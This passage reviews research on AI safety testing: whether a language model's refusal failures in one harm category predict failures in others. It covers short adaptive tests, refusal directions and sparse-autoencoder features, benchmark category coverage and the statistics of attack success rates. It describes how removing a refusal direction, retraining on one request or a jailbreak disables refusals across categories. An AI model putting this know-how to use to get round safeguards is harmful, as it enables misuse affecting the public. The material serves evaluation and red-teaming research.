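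The cutoff is −0.87, the score that a tenth of the 171 unaltered models fell below, so the false-positive rate is 10% by design. A standard normal curve would have put the cutoff at −1.28. Sinharay explains that this would flag too few cases because estimating *θ* from the same answers makes *l*<sub>z</sub> vary less than a standard normal variable does.

A 10% false-positive rate is high if tampering is rare. If one model in twenty were selectively cautious, about two flags in three would be false alarms. But a flag on an unaltered model can still be useful. Unless the low score was just chance, the model has a strange pattern, which may be a good reason not to predict its failures on fraud from its failures on weapons.

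A short adaptive test is badly suited to this check. It mostly uses prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer, and the weight *w* is zero at *P* = 0.5. It stays short by skipping prompts with predictable answers, which are the ones that would expose a model that breaks the order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got nearly the same detection rates with 100 requests as with 196 when they used the plain wording, but 100 is still far more than ten. A tester with 100 answers spread over several categories can also look at the failures in each category directly.

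### One trait for each benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one trait to HarmBench, whereas Stewart and colleagues found that one trait was too few. But the two studies didn't use the same set of requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list 296 HarmBench items, which is what would remain after removing the 100 copyright requests and a few others. In Stewart and colleagues' audit, a second trait helped only slightly when the copyright requests were excluded. The person-fit test also left out the contextual requests.

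Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked their design by fitting one to four traits directly to all the individual prompts. Adding traits slightly improved predictions of held-out models' answers. Averaged over all the answers, the typical probability given to the true outcome rose from about 66% with one trait to 67% with two and 68% with three. This supports their conclusion that the eight benchmarks measure more than one thing, but the check wasn't designed to show whether cybercrime and harassment requests within HarmBench need separate traits.

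Whether that matters depends on what the tester wants to predict. If two traits correlate strongly, a single *θ* that blends them can predict the total HarmBench score well, because the total blends them too. But it can't show that a model is strong on one and weak on the other. Adaptive testing adds another risk, because the selection rule doesn't require the ten prompts to cover every subject. If the most informative prompts were about cybercrime, the estimate would mostly reflect how the model responds to cybercrime prompts.

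A hidden second trait could also distort the person-fit check. An ordinary model that is strict about cybercrime and lax about harassment would look irregular when measured against a single *θ*. That result would be a false positive in a test for tampering, but it would help in deciding whether to extrapolate. The statistic alone doesn't show which category is causing the misfit.

Spagliardi and colleagues also fitted one trait to each benchmark, and they did include HarmBench's copyright requests. They accept that safety "might not constitute a single latent trait" and recommend trying several traits in future work.

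### Where the predictions stop

Both studies support the fairly narrow use of estimating a model's score on a whole set of prompts from its answers to a few of them, once someone has measured *a* and *b* on many similar models. That could be valuable to a developer who wants to check every new version during training.

Inferring failures on fraud from failures on biological weapons requires extrapolation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which tries to predict models' answers across many tasks, distinguishes this from interpolation. Interpolation predicts answers to new items in tasks the tester has observed, while extrapolation predicts answers to items in other tasks. The short safety tests interpolate, because the adaptive procedure can pick prompts from anywhere in the benchmark whose score it predicts. To test extrapolation, a tester would have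 to estimate *θ* from the weapons requests alone and compare the predictions with the model's answers about fraud. Neither study reports doing this.

The new model also has to resemble the old ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random, and 36 of the 192 came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so many held-out models must have had close relatives among those used for calibration. The newest Anthropic models in the set are from the Claude 4.5 series, which is older than the three Claude models that Franco attacked. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that *a* and *b* describe a prompt only relative to the models that supplied the answers. A prompt that distinguished well between the models of 2025 may be useless once every new model refuses it.

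Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 ability benchmarks and found that they were much less accurate for models stronger than those used for calibration. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result. When methods were calibrated only on weaker models and tested only on the top 30%, the plain average of a random sample beat every structured method except one.

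*Zipbench* (2026) is more encouraging. Its method predicted the accuracy of stronger models from weaker ones with an average error of 0.032, and an older method based on item response theory had an average error of 0.039. Other methods in the comparison did far worse, with errors of up to 0.28. These studies measured ability rather than refusal. Extrapolating to new models may well be harder for safety, because developers can abruptly change a model's behaviour by retraining it or adding a filter.

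Predictions based on a model's earlier answers can go out of date even when its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one commercial service twice, two months apart, using the same model name. Its scored answers differed on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. The provider had apparently changed the model or the way it ran.

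There are also statistical reasons for caution. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which statisticians developed the standard methods. An exam board may have thousands of candidates, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had fewer than 200 models for more than 5,000 prompts. Their penalty on extreme values makes the estimates more stable but can't make up for having so few models.

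The calibration mostly doesn't cover attacks either. One of the eight benchmarks, AHB, tests whether models still refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles, and it falls on the same factor as HarmBench. This is some evidence that models that are strict about plain requests are also strict about disguised ones. But it is weak evidence of how models respond to an attacker who adapts to each refusal, and Kaiyom and colleagues found that even one automated attack changed the ranking of the models. To predict failures under a particular jailbreak, a tester would have to measure *a* and *b* again with that jailbreak in place.

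Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that a shortened test shows only that fewer prompts can reproduce the full benchmark's result, not that the benchmark predicts safety after release. They also collected only one answer to each prompt, with the randomness in the models' word choice set to zero, so their results can't show how often a refused request would succeed on a later attempt.

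## What refusals of different harms share inside the model

Benchmark scores suggest that models strict about one kind of harm tend to be strict about others, but the scores don't show why. Zhang, Patel and colleagues attributed the pattern to a refusal mechanism shared by all categories. If such a mechanism exists, an attack that disables it for a question about pathogens should also work for a question about fraud. A failure in one category is much weaker evidence about the others if each has its own mechanism.

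Researchers can look for the mechanism behind refusals in open-weight models because they can read and alter the models' internal calculations. Their findings apply only to the model, not to any separate filter a developer adds.

### One direction for refusal

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer before it picks the next token. A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Moving the activations in one direction might make the model's output more formal, and another direction might make it more cheerful.

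Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

*r* = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests).

They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing *r* from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With *r* added, one model refused a request to list the health benefits of yoga, with the answer that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

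This was strong evidence for a shared mechanism, but Arditi and colleagues averaged all the harmful requests together, so they couldn't tell whether weapons and fraud also had directions of their own. Removing the shared direction also worked much better on some models than on others. After the removal, with each model's standard instructions in place, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of a set of HarmBench requests, but Llama 2 7B did so for only 22.6%. Something besides this direction seems to have supported refusal in Llama 2.

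### Several directions with a common part

Later studies found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from three families each had up to five independent directions that controlled refusal. Mixtures of these directions also controlled it. The directions did not correspond to categories of harm such as weapons or fraud.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crime, while others had nothing to do with safety, such as refusals of questions too vague to answer.

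Joad and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. They rightly conclude that the directions are distinct, but a score of 0.5 is still a lot of overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. The directions for harmful requests were more similar to one another than to the rest.

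Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more. With the hate speech or crime direction, Gemma refused all 200 test requests, half of which were harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the reason the model gave, such as a moral objection or a lack of information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports separate directions for refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to danger, but adding either one generally increased both kinds of refusal.

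Removing a direction gave different results. The table shows how many of the harmful requests each model had refused were no longer refused after the removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

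A simple model could explain why one category's direction has much less effect than a mixture's. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all the parts equal in length and at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Each direction has a similarity of 0.71 with the shared part, but the average of all eleven has a similarity of 0.96 with it, because averaging shrinks the separate parts. If this is right, the categories do share a mechanism, but examples from one category alone identify it only imprecisely.

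The low figures for single directions may not be reliable. Joad and colleagues write that removing a general safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, which show that removing the same direction ended only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal involves at least two steps, detecting that a request is harmful and then declining it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each step in three open models. In one test, they gave a model a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked it whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at no, even though it makes a model refuse ordinary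 requests.

Refusal directions are more similar across categories than harm directions are. In Qwen2 7B, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions of other categories, while the figure for refusal directions was 0.89. The refusal figure is well above the similarities Joad and colleagues found, possibly because all of Zhao and colleagues' categories were harms.

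The researchers also tried to make the model classify harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence as harmless. Reversing that category's own harm direction worked every time, as did reversing the one for adult content, but reversing the one for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time. The model seems to represent hate and adult content in much the same way, and political campaigning differently. These are the best results from any layer, so they probably overstate the method's reliability.

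If recognizing harm is partly specific to each category and refusal is mostly shared across categories, whether we can infer one failure from another depends on which step failed. An attack that suppresses refusal should work in many categories, but disguising a request about explosives as chemistry homework may hide only that harm.

### Shared features in seven categories

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines the two steps in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as violence or drugs.

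Yeo and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven harm categories, they identified 20 features that strongly influenced refusal. Seven of the 20 were common to every category in Gemma, and ten in Llama.

In all seven categories, suppressing the shared features produced many more harmful answers than suppressing the specific ones. Yeo and colleagues were surprised that this held even when the specific features came from the category they were testing. Suppressing only the specific features had little effect in Llama and more in Gemma.

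The specific features still contributed, mostly by activating the shared ones. Suppressing the specific features reduced the activity of the shared features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the specific features represent kinds of harm and that the shared ones produce the refusal.

They also measured how jailbreaks affect these features by comparing each successful jailbreak with a plain version of the same request that the model refused. The shared refusal features were 73% less active under the jailbreak in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma and 10% less active in Llama. Failed jailbreaks reduced the activity of the refusal features by only 18% in Gemma and 10% in Llama. This is probably the best evidence that a jailbreak that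 works in one category can work in another, because it shows that successful attacks weaken the refusal features the categories share.

Two choices in the study bias it towards finding a shared mechanism. Yeo and colleagues considered only features that resembled a single overall refusal direction, which makes features common to all categories easier to find. They also dropped four of their eleven categories, the ones that the models refused no more than 80% of the time. The link between harm and refusal is most likely to be weak or missing in those four.

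*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), however, reports that in Gemma 2 9B, removing the features associated with one category reduced refusals mainly in that category. The paper covers only two categories, but its result suggests that category-specific features can matter more than they did in Llama. It also describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a separate direction for each category and then controlled the directions separately. How much the categories share may therefore depend partly on how a developer trains the model.

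### Reading the category from the activations

The subject of a harmful request is easy to find in a model's activations. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on more than 10,000 harmful prompts to sort them into ten overlapping categories, then tested it on 982 others. The classifier used only Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

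AUROC is the chance that the readout ranks a random prompt from a category above a random prompt from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. Of the ten categories, the readout scored lowest on harassment, at 0.889, and highest on hate, at 0.972. It scored 0.961 on criminal planning and 0.904 on violence.

The readout shows that information about the harm category is present in the model, but not that the model decides on refusal category by category. Much of that information probably comes straight from the wording, since a prompt about heroin contains different words from one about passwords. The average score was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers and rose only to 0.937 at the best layer. A model also needs to represent a request's subject to answer it, so the information would be there even if the model never refused anything.

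Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the test did not require the readout to separate requests the model refuses from those it answers. Howard and colleagues trained another readout to do this, and it predicted refusal very accurately (AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across seven models), but this result is also a correlation. To find out whether refusal depends on the category, researchers would have to change only the category information and see whether refusal changed. The experiments by Yeo and colleagues come closer because they altered the features.

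Qwen2.5 refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests in another test set, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I", whatever the subject. This is consistent with refusals of different harms sharing a final step, though a model with a separate mechanism for each harm could also have learned the same stock phrase for all of them.

### A changed model and a single failure

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that retraining an open-weight model on one mild request had made it more permissive in every category of SORRY-Bench. This is good evidence that refusals in different categories depend on something they share, but much weaker evidence that one harmful answer predicts others.

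Retraining changes the parameters that a model uses for every request, so it can disable safeguards against many harms at once, including fraud. When an unchanged model gives one harmful answer, its parameters stay the same and the next request meets the same safeguards, so the answer reveals only one gap in them. The experiments that add or remove directions also change the model's workings, so they too show what happens when the model itself is altered.

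A jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can weaken the shared refusal features while it is in the prompt, as Yeo and colleagues found. If the same jailbreak can also be used with a request about fraud, it may well weaken them there too. The effect ends when the jailbreak is removed, so a tester should expect refusals of other requests to fail under that attack, but not when users make those requests plainly.

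A single harmful answer may also be the result of chance. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused when they always chose the most likely next word, and sampled ten answers to each prompt with a lot of randomness. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not all of these answers were failures. Still, a tester who sees one such answer may have found only an unlikely sample from a model whose refusal mechanism works as well as before.

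### Subjects that safety training may not reach

The alternative to the shared mechanism is mismatched generalisation. A model learns about nearly every subject from the huge amount of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse. The model may therefore know a subject well without having learned to refuse harmful requests about it.

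A model's failure on an obscure customs fraud may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles phishing, which it may refuse reliably. Even if all refusals share one mechanism, the customs request may never activate it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some indirect support. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developer also published earlier versions from its training, the directions for moral content formed during pretraining and survived the later stages. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to the nearest equivalent before safety training. Removing the refusal direction ended the model's refusals but hardly changed its moral judgements.

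Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests to test what refusal depends on. In OLMo-3, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement drew on much broader moral content. Such a model could judge an act to be wrong and still help with it. But results varied between models, and in Llama 3.1 8B refusal responded to broad moral content. Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models refuse a substantial number of requests even before safety training, so refusal may not be as new to safety-trained models as it looks in OLMo-3.

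The narrow signal may still cover rare subjects, since a general signal of harm might work well for customs fraud without any examples of it. Zhao and colleagues give a better reason for doubt, because the harm directions they found varied by category. They also built a detector from the model's harm signal and warn that it can fail on kinds of requests unlike those used to build it.

However, they also found that when models answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, the activations usually still resembled those for harmful requests that the models refused. The models seem to have represented these requests as harmful but answered them anyway. Safety training may have failed to connect those harms to refusal, which would fit mismatched generalisation. But many of the requests came from SORRY-Bench, which includes subjects such as medical and legal advice, and some developers may have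 wanted their models to answer.

The strongest evidence against mismatched generalisation is that small changes to a model can have wide effects on what it refuses. One direction controlled refusal of many kinds of harm, and retraining on one request weakened refusals in every category in Microsoft's test. Training a model to refuse phishing might therefore also teach it to refuse customs fraud. But refusal may not spread as widely as its loss does, because strengthening a shared mechanism does nothing for a subject that was never connected to it.

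None of these studies directly tested whether a model refuses harmful requests about a subject left out of its refusal training. A fair test would compare that model with a second copy trained with the subject included, using the same requests for both. The studies also used fairly small open models, mostly with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may connect harm and refusal more thoroughly.

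Testers who can't see inside a model can get some evidence by sending the same request without the jailbreak. If the model consistently refuses the plain version, it has some safeguard for that subject, and the jailbreak got past it. The same jailbreak then has a reasonable chance of working on fraud requests. If the model answers the plain version too, its safety training may not have covered the subject, and the tester has to test fraud directly. Such a gap may explain why the UK AI Security Institute's testers got answers to malicious requests without a jailbreak.

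## Which request categories misuse tests cover

Testers have to test each subject separately if results on one are a poor guide to another, but public benchmarks cover some subjects much better than others. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the prompts in ten earlier safety test sets by subject and found that fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and breaking into computer systems were heavily overrepresented. There were about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm, and some sets had nothing on subjects such as political campaigning.

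The mix of request categories in a test set affects the total score. If most of the prompts are about fraud, improving a model's refusals of fraud requests will raise the score far more than improving its refusals of self-harm requests. Anyone who treats the total as a measure of general safety is using the fraud results to predict how the model handles self-harm requests, probably without noticing.

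### How SORRY-Bench chose its categories

Xie and colleagues started with the categories of the ten older sets and split up the vague ones. "Illegal activities", for instance, became fraud, crimes against animals and several others. GPT-4 assigned the old prompts to the new categories. Four of the researchers then read every prompt that fit none of the categories and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one, repeating the process until all four were satisfied. They ended up with 44 categories of ten prompts each. Many categories had too few usable old prompts, so the researchers wrote new prompts, and only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier ones.

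This method mostly finds subjects that somebody has already tested. It would miss the obscure customs fraud mentioned earlier unless one of the previous teams had thought of it.

Narrow categories have the advantage of separating requests a developer allows from requests it forbids. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult content but refused every request to write sexually explicit material. OpenAI's published rules at the time allowed the first and forbade the second. A single category for sexual content would have given GPT-4o a middling score, suggesting a weak safeguard even though the model was mostly following its developer's rules.

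Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and counted a prompt as answered if the model gave substantial help, even with a warning. On average, the models answered 9% to 11% of plain requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, the three categories they refused most often. Most models readily gave legal advice. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused all ten prompts, so developers can usually guard a category if they want to, at least against plain requests.

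These models date from 2024 or earlier. In the newer test by Li and colleagues, which reused many of the prompts, specialised advice was still the least refused category, but child sexual exploitation was not among the most refused. But the two tests define their categories differently and include few prompts per category.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* entry in a database of AI tests lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means the best models score too close to the top to tell apart. A high total can still hide a weak category, because a model that answered all ten prompts in one category and refused everything else would score nearly 98%.

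### Categories from laws and from a hazard list

AIR-Bench 2024 takes its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which assesses the benchmark against a checklist. These sources add subjects that a list of crimes would miss, such as asking a model to decide from a personal profile whether someone is financially eligible, since several governments regulate automated decisions. But regulators and company lawyers write about harms they already know, and the paper criticizes AIR-Bench for not specifying what risks might arise outside those institutions. The test also uses only single messages, so it can't measure how a model behaves over a long conversation, and it doesn't explain how its scores relate to risk in real use. The paper suggests adding an explicit safety margin when extrapolating from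 the scores to a deployed model.

*AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a list of 12 hazards. Some are physical, some cause psychological, social or economic damage, and some depend on the situation. A short list makes it easier to test each hazard with many prompts, but each hazard then covers many kinds of request, and a model may refuse some kinds and answer others. The benchmark covers text from general-purpose chatbots, not harm that an AI agent does by using tools, such as breaking into a computer network.

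### When wording looks like category

Suppose the biology prompts in a test bluntly ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while the fraud prompts ask for a polite email from a bank requesting account details. If a model refuses the biology prompts more often, it may have a stronger safeguard for biology, or the difference may arise because only the biology prompts make the harm obvious.

Wording can have an effect this large. Xie and colleagues rewrote all 440 prompts in 20 ways and tried them on eight models. GPT-4o answered 30% of the original prompts, which were all commands. It answered 32% when they were questions, 49% when they used technical terms, and 82% to 95% when they used persuasion, depending on which of five kinds. The largest increase, 65 percentage points, is larger than the 48-point gap between the most and least refused categories in Li and colleagues' test.

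The same rewording can also have opposite effects on different models. Translating requests into Tamil raised the share that Llama 3 8B answered from 22% to 55%, but lowered Mistral 7B's from 67% to 18%. Xie and colleagues found that Mistral struggled with Tamil, and useless answers counted as refusals, so its lower share did not mean it had become more careful.

A matched design can separate the effect of the category from the effect of the wording:

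1. Choose requests in each category that reviewers rate as about equally specific and equally clear in their harm.
2. Write every request in the same set of wordings, such as a blunt command and an indirect request.
3. Send each version the same number of times, with the same model settings, and judge all the answers by the same standard.
4. Compare the categories separately for each wording.

The results might look like this invented example.

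| Failure rate | Blunt command | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 30% |
| Fraud | 10% | 60% |

A test that used only blunt prompts for biology and only indirect prompts for fraud would report failure rates of 5% for biology and 60% for fraud, a gap of 55 points. Fraud is less guarded in this example, but the gap is 5 points when both categories get blunt prompts and 30 points when both get indirect ones.

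SORRY-Bench comes close to this design because it applies the same 20 rewordings to every category. However, its original prompts can still differ in how blunt or specific they are, even though all are phrased as commands. The main results also report each rewording's effect for all categories combined, so they don't show whether, say, technical terms weaken refusals about weapons more than refusals about fraud.

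Adding harmless requests on each subject to misuse tests would help explain a model's refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology research prompts, at several levels of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. At the lowest risk level, where every prompt was written to be a legitimate research request, three models still refused more than half. If one of those models also refuses dangerous biology requests, it may simply be avoiding the subject.

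Requests from some categories are awkward to match in form. A biology request usually asks for information, whereas a harassment request asks for the harmful text itself, so there may be no natural way to phrase both alike.

### How many prompts a category needs

Ten prompts per category make SORRY-Bench balanced and cheap to run, but they can't establish that any one category is safe. If a model fails on a share *p* of the prompts in a category, the chance that it passes *n* independent prompts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

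*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Prompts in the category | Upper bound after no failures | Test of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | SORRY-Bench |
| 18 | 15% | AIR-Bench, on average |
| 24 | 12% | Maple and colleagues |
| 100 | 3% | Ren and colleagues |
| 300 | 1% | |

A model that passes all ten self-harm prompts could therefore still fail on a quarter of all such prompts. Lowering the bound to 1% in all 44 categories would take 13,200 prompts, 30 times as many as SORRY-Bench has. A tester could use fewer prompts by choosing them statistically, as in the previous studies of short tests, but those methods estimate a total score, not a failure rate for each category.

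Small samples can also produce rankings that reflect only chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of 44 categories. With ten prompts per category, about 26 categories would show no failures, 14 would show one, and 4 would show two or more. Someone ranking them would conclude that four were badly guarded and 26 were very strong, though the true failure rate is the same in all of them. Even the difference between no failures in ten prompts and four in ten isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

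The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, and rewordings of one request are not. SORRY-Bench has 210 prompts per category if one counts the originals and all the rewordings, but only ten underlying requests. For *m* versions of each request, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between results for different versions of the same request. With 21 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 210 prompts are worth about 19 independent ones. Asking the same ten questions again and again has the same problem.

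The prompts should also be a fair sample of the requests the tester cares about. NIST, the US standards agency, used 22 models and three popular benchmarks to test a statistical method for estimating how models would do on questions beyond those in a benchmark. It reports that the method measures uncertainty more efficiently than existing ones. Such a method can account for chance in which fraud prompts were included in a test, but it is little help in estimating how a model would handle a category with no prompts.

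### When two success rates can be compared

Even when a tester has enough prompts, a difference in attack success rates between categories, such as 10% in biology and 30% in fraud, is meaningful only if other conditions hold. Chouldechova and colleagues explain these conditions for comparisons of models or attack methods, and most of their argument applies to categories too.

They argue that an attack success rate is only an estimate of an underlying probability, so the tester first has to define that probability. The definition has to cover which answers count as successes, which requests the attacker might make and how often, and what resources, knowledge and access the attacker has. It also has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets at each request and how to combine the results.

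Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate accurately measures its probability. They give the example of a medical trial in which more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one. That result would not show that the new drug is better, however large the trial. They think jailbreak studies often make this kind of comparison, as when one compared the best of 392 answers with a single answer.

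Giving every prompt the same number of attempts solves only part of the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers from two Llama 2 models for each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the answers became more random.

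As an extreme example, suppose 20 of 100 biology prompts always work and the other 80 never do, while each of 100 fraud prompts works 20% of the time. A tester who samples one answer per prompt will find that about 20% of prompts work in both categories, but one who samples 49 will find that 20% of the biology prompts and almost 100% of the fraud prompts work at least once. Any ranking of categories therefore has to include the number of attempts per prompt.

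Accurate measurement depends partly on the prompts. The study described earlier, whose political prompts were mostly borderline, had the same problem in other categories. In some, including adult content, models answered 80% to 94% of the prompts without any jailbreak. One adult prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which few people would consider dangerous.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge, and changing the judge can reverse which model looks more vulnerable. In another study they cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Xie and colleagues also found problems with simple judges when they compared automatic and human verdicts on thousands of answers. On a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement, searching for stock refusal phrases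 scored 37%, and a small model trained for the task scored 81%. AdvBench results scored by text matching therefore deserve some suspicion.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a test measures, checking that answering each prompt would be a failure, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Testers who compare categories should also report those errors by category.

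Few published comparisons of categories would fully meet this standard. But a large enough gap can be credible even if the comparison was somewhat sloppy. A bad judge or a few odd prompts could hardly explain the thirtyfold gap the UK AI Security Institute reported between biology and other categories.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary guideline, is the most relevant official text. It was still a draft when its second public consultation ended in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, listed no final version as of December 2025.

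The draft recommends that, before training a model, developers list the ways people might misuse it. Each entry should name the attacker, the steps needed to do harm, the steps the model could help with, and the resulting harm. Developers should also explain why they think the list has "adequate coverage", but the recommendation doesn't define "adequate". The main examples are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people. A developer could presumably follow the draft carefully and still do little testing on harassment.

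NIST warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence of performance on an untested task, even when the two seem related. If the tasks are only distantly related, it would use results on one as evidence about the other only where a large error is acceptable.

A red team often can't attempt the real harm, so it attempts a substitute, which NIST says should be at least as easy to achieve. If safeguards keep the team from achieving the substitute, they would probably prevent the real harm too. Like the earlier inference from "holds on B" to "holds on A", this works only if the substitute really is at least as easy.

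Guidance from Britain's AI Security Institute focuses on safeguards, the technical measures developers use to prevent misuse. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan, in five principles, for evaluating them. A more recent post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Evaluating safeguards one at a time makes sense for a developer with a biology filter to check, but it may leave fraud untested if the developer has built no specific safeguard against it.

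In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published advice on good practice in evaluating AI systems (NAAIMES, 2026). The advice excludes red-teaming, refusal testing and the interpretation of results.

### Testing a few categories deeply or many lightly

A team with limited time has three reasons to concentrate on a few categories. First, severe categories need more testing, because an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate may be tolerable for rude jokes but not for nerve agents. Second, some attacks take hours to develop. The UK AI Security Institute's team needed about 5 hours to break one model's biology safeguards, so a team that gave one hour to each of five categories would probably have found no failure in biology. Third, a failure in a severe, well-guarded category helps to predict failures in categories the team never tried.

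That last advantage disappears when the model's safeguards hold in the severe category, which is the result developers want. It may also be hard to choose the right categories in advance. A fixed list of severe subjects would have missed Fable 5.1's weakness on psychological manipulation, which Franco found by testing many subjects. Developers may also focus on the categories they expect outsiders to test, which would make those categories less and less typical of the rest.

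Light tests find frequent failures more reliably than the wide upper bounds suggest. If a model fails on 30% of the prompts in a category, ten prompts will reveal at least one failure 97% of the time. But if it fails on only 1%, ten prompts will reveal no failures 90% of the time.

Testing in two stages therefore seems best. A team could send ten prompts in each of 44 categories, then send 300 more in each of the three most severe categories and the three with the worst results. This would take 2,240 prompts, about a sixth of the number needed to send 300 in every category, and leave time for skilled people to attack the severe categories by hand. NIST recommends a similar order for testing dangerous capabilities, starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. The second stage needs new prompts because some of the categories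 with the worst first-stage results will have got them by chance.

This plan would still miss some problems. A category that isn't especially severe and fails on 5% of prompts has a 60% chance of showing no failures in the first stage. If the first stage uses only plain requests, it will also miss categories that look strong until someone attacks them, as indiscriminate weapons did in Maple and colleagues' results. The team should put at least some of the first-stage prompts inside a known jailbreak, using the same one in every category.

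## From failures in testing to failures in use

A red-team failure rate depends partly on how many prompts the testers choose to devote to each subject. Once a model is public, its users determine how often each subject comes up, so the failure rate in use can be far from the rate in testing.

Suppose a model fails on 40% of a rare kind of harmful request, such as help with a pathogen, and on 2% of a common kind, such as help with fraud. A test split evenly between the two reports 21%. In use, perhaps only one harmful request in 10,000 is of the rare kind. To get the rate in use, multiply each category's failure rate *f* by its share *w* of the requests, then add the results:

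Σ *w* × *f* = 0.0001 × 0.40 + 0.9999 × 0.02 ≈ 0.020.

The failure rate in use is about 2.0%, roughly a tenth of the rate in testing. A million harmful requests would produce 40 rare failures and about 20,000 common ones. If the developer fixed every rare failure, the overall rate would fall only from 2.004% to 2.000%.

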